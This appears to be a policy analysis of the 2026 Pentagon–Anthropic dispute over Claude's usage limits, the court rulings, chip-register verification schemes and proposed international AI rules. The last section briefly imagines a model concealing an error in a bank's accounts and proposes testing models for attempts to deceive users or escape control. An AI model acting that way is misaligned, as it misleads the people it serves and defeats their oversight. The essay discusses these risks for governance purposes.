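Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the department's case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and had sought an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this complaint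 to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon had reason to worry that a commander might have to telephone a supplier during an attack. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. It also noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here".

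### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. It also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the law Hegseth had used. That law's definition refers to sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

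On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the designation.

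The district court relied on undisputed evidence that a delivered model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it, whereas the appeals court emphasised that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains, and cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, as calling the model a "fundamental black box". As the government conceded in the district court, that description applies to every frontier model, so it is a better argument for testing them all than for excluding one supplier.

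On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

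The Pentagon has meanwhile changed suppliers. Michael told Vincent in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and that users of Palantir's Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. In October, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had no operational impact. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in describing the change as painless. The BBC, as relayed by the Korean outlet iNews24, reported that removing Claude took about two months longer than planned because so many systems contained it.

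OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, and barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, and Trump has already ordered an update of the main directive. Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, told Anthropic's staff that the safety layer in the deal was "safety theater". The full terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted do not appear to be public. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" applies to every AI supplier, so all three have presumably agreed to such a clause.

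### Should a supplier be able to restrict an army?

Amodei argues that companies should set limits because developers know best how their models fail. Similarly, an aircraft maker can state the speed at which a wing may break, and a pilot would be unwise to ignore it. A company can also act while a legislature is still debating. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a brief to the appeals court, as did former heads of the American armed services.

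The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the opposing case that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to fight. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Wei and Shu (2026) develop this point in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They want the state to control which models it uses, when it updates them, what limits apply and who approves an action. They argue that even when a person formally makes every decision, the supplier's rules can determine which options that person sees.

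Anthropic's two limits raise different questions. Whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon is largely a matter of evidence, so the Pentagon could answer that objection by publishing test results or showing them to Congress. Legislators should decide how far a government may monitor its own citizens. A company is a poor substitute because voters can't remove it, and another company might object to a use that most of them support.

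Neither limit covers the officer who approves strikes on forty buildings in two minutes, because a person formally approves the attack. A limit that only one supplier imposes also stops applying when the customer switches to another supplier. Wei and Shu propose a state-owned layer of software that sends tasks to interchangeable models, applies the state's own rules and keeps the logs. Limits would then stay in place when the supplier changed, and inspectors or legislators would know where to find them. But a government that wanted no limits could run the software without any.

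Company policies are an even weaker basis for rules between rivals. China has little reason to match a clause in an American company's contract. Asked in March about the Pentagon's demand, the Chinese defence spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military", as Xinhua reported, but did not mention any limits that Chinese companies place on China's forces.

### Counting chips and training runs

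If states agreed on rules for frontier models, each would want to check that the others were complying, and the chips used for training are easier to count than software.

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international register of chip factories, advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors would compare the chips the factories made with those in the data centres. A gap would suggest smuggling or a hidden site.

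States could also report every training run above a set amount of computation. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A state with only 10,000 registered chips would need more than nine months, so inspectors could use the register to help judge whether a report was plausible.

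A hardware-enabled guarantee would add a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. Because rivals would not trust each other's designs, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each supply a processor and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. They also suggest that inspectors take apart about one device in a thousand. If a cheat introduced 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Their chance of catching a single altered device would be only one in a thousand, and one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

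| Question about a rival's military | Could checks on chips and data centres answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has it trained a larger model than it declared? | Probably, if most chips are on the register |
| Is it running the version that it tested? | Possibly, if its chips carry guarantees |
| Has it copied a model to a small server at a headquarters? | Probably not |
| Is the model ranking targets or planning supply routes? | Not without access to the prompts or outputs |
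| Did an officer review the target list? | No |

Training a frontier model requires a large site, but running the finished model can take only a few chips, and adapting it to military work usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape their system, because they mainly want to govern the most powerful models. That may be tolerable in an agreement on how companies train such models, but it would be a serious weakness in one on how armies use them. Armies are also unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into a classified data centre.

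### The Manchester Compact and other proposals

Recent proposals for rules between states have mostly concerned how companies develop frontier models. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears human extinction from AI, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap training runs and move advanced chips into monitored sites. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and scientists launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which unusually covered both civilian and military dangers. They asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, and their examples included AI that copies itself and AI that launches nuclear weapons.

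On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposal's core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

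The G20 includes China, India, Russia and the United States, none of which endorsed the A Coruña text. But it decides by consensus, and Trump rejected global AI rules as recently as the Shenzhen summit. There appears to be no public statement on whether the compact would cover armed forces. If it did, the word "always" would set a stricter requirement than any those four governments have accepted for their weapons, and they would probably ask for an exemption or weaker wording.

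The main argument for keeping military AI out of agreements on civilian AI is that disputes over military rules could weaken the whole agreement. In Geneva, Russia's objections to binding rules on weapons weakened a text that most states wanted. Secrecy is another reason. A company can report that its model concealed an error in a bank's accounts, but it would need permission to report the same fault in a war plan, and might never learn of it. The aims also differ, since civilian safety standards are meant to prevent injury, while the law of armed conflict regulates deliberate killing.

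However, a complete exemption would let a developer avoid the rules by doing its riskiest work under a defence contract. Governments could narrow the exemption by dividing duties between the developer and the user. Developers would test every frontier model for attempts to deceive its users or escape their control before delivering it, and would repeat the tests on military versions. They could share the results only with their own government. Rules on targets, weapons and officers' decisions would stay in military agreements. Defence ministries have some reason to accept this division, because they also want models that follow orders, and Trump's June memorandum already requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. The US-Chinese dialogue might be a place to start, since Bessent expects it to cover methods for testing models before release.
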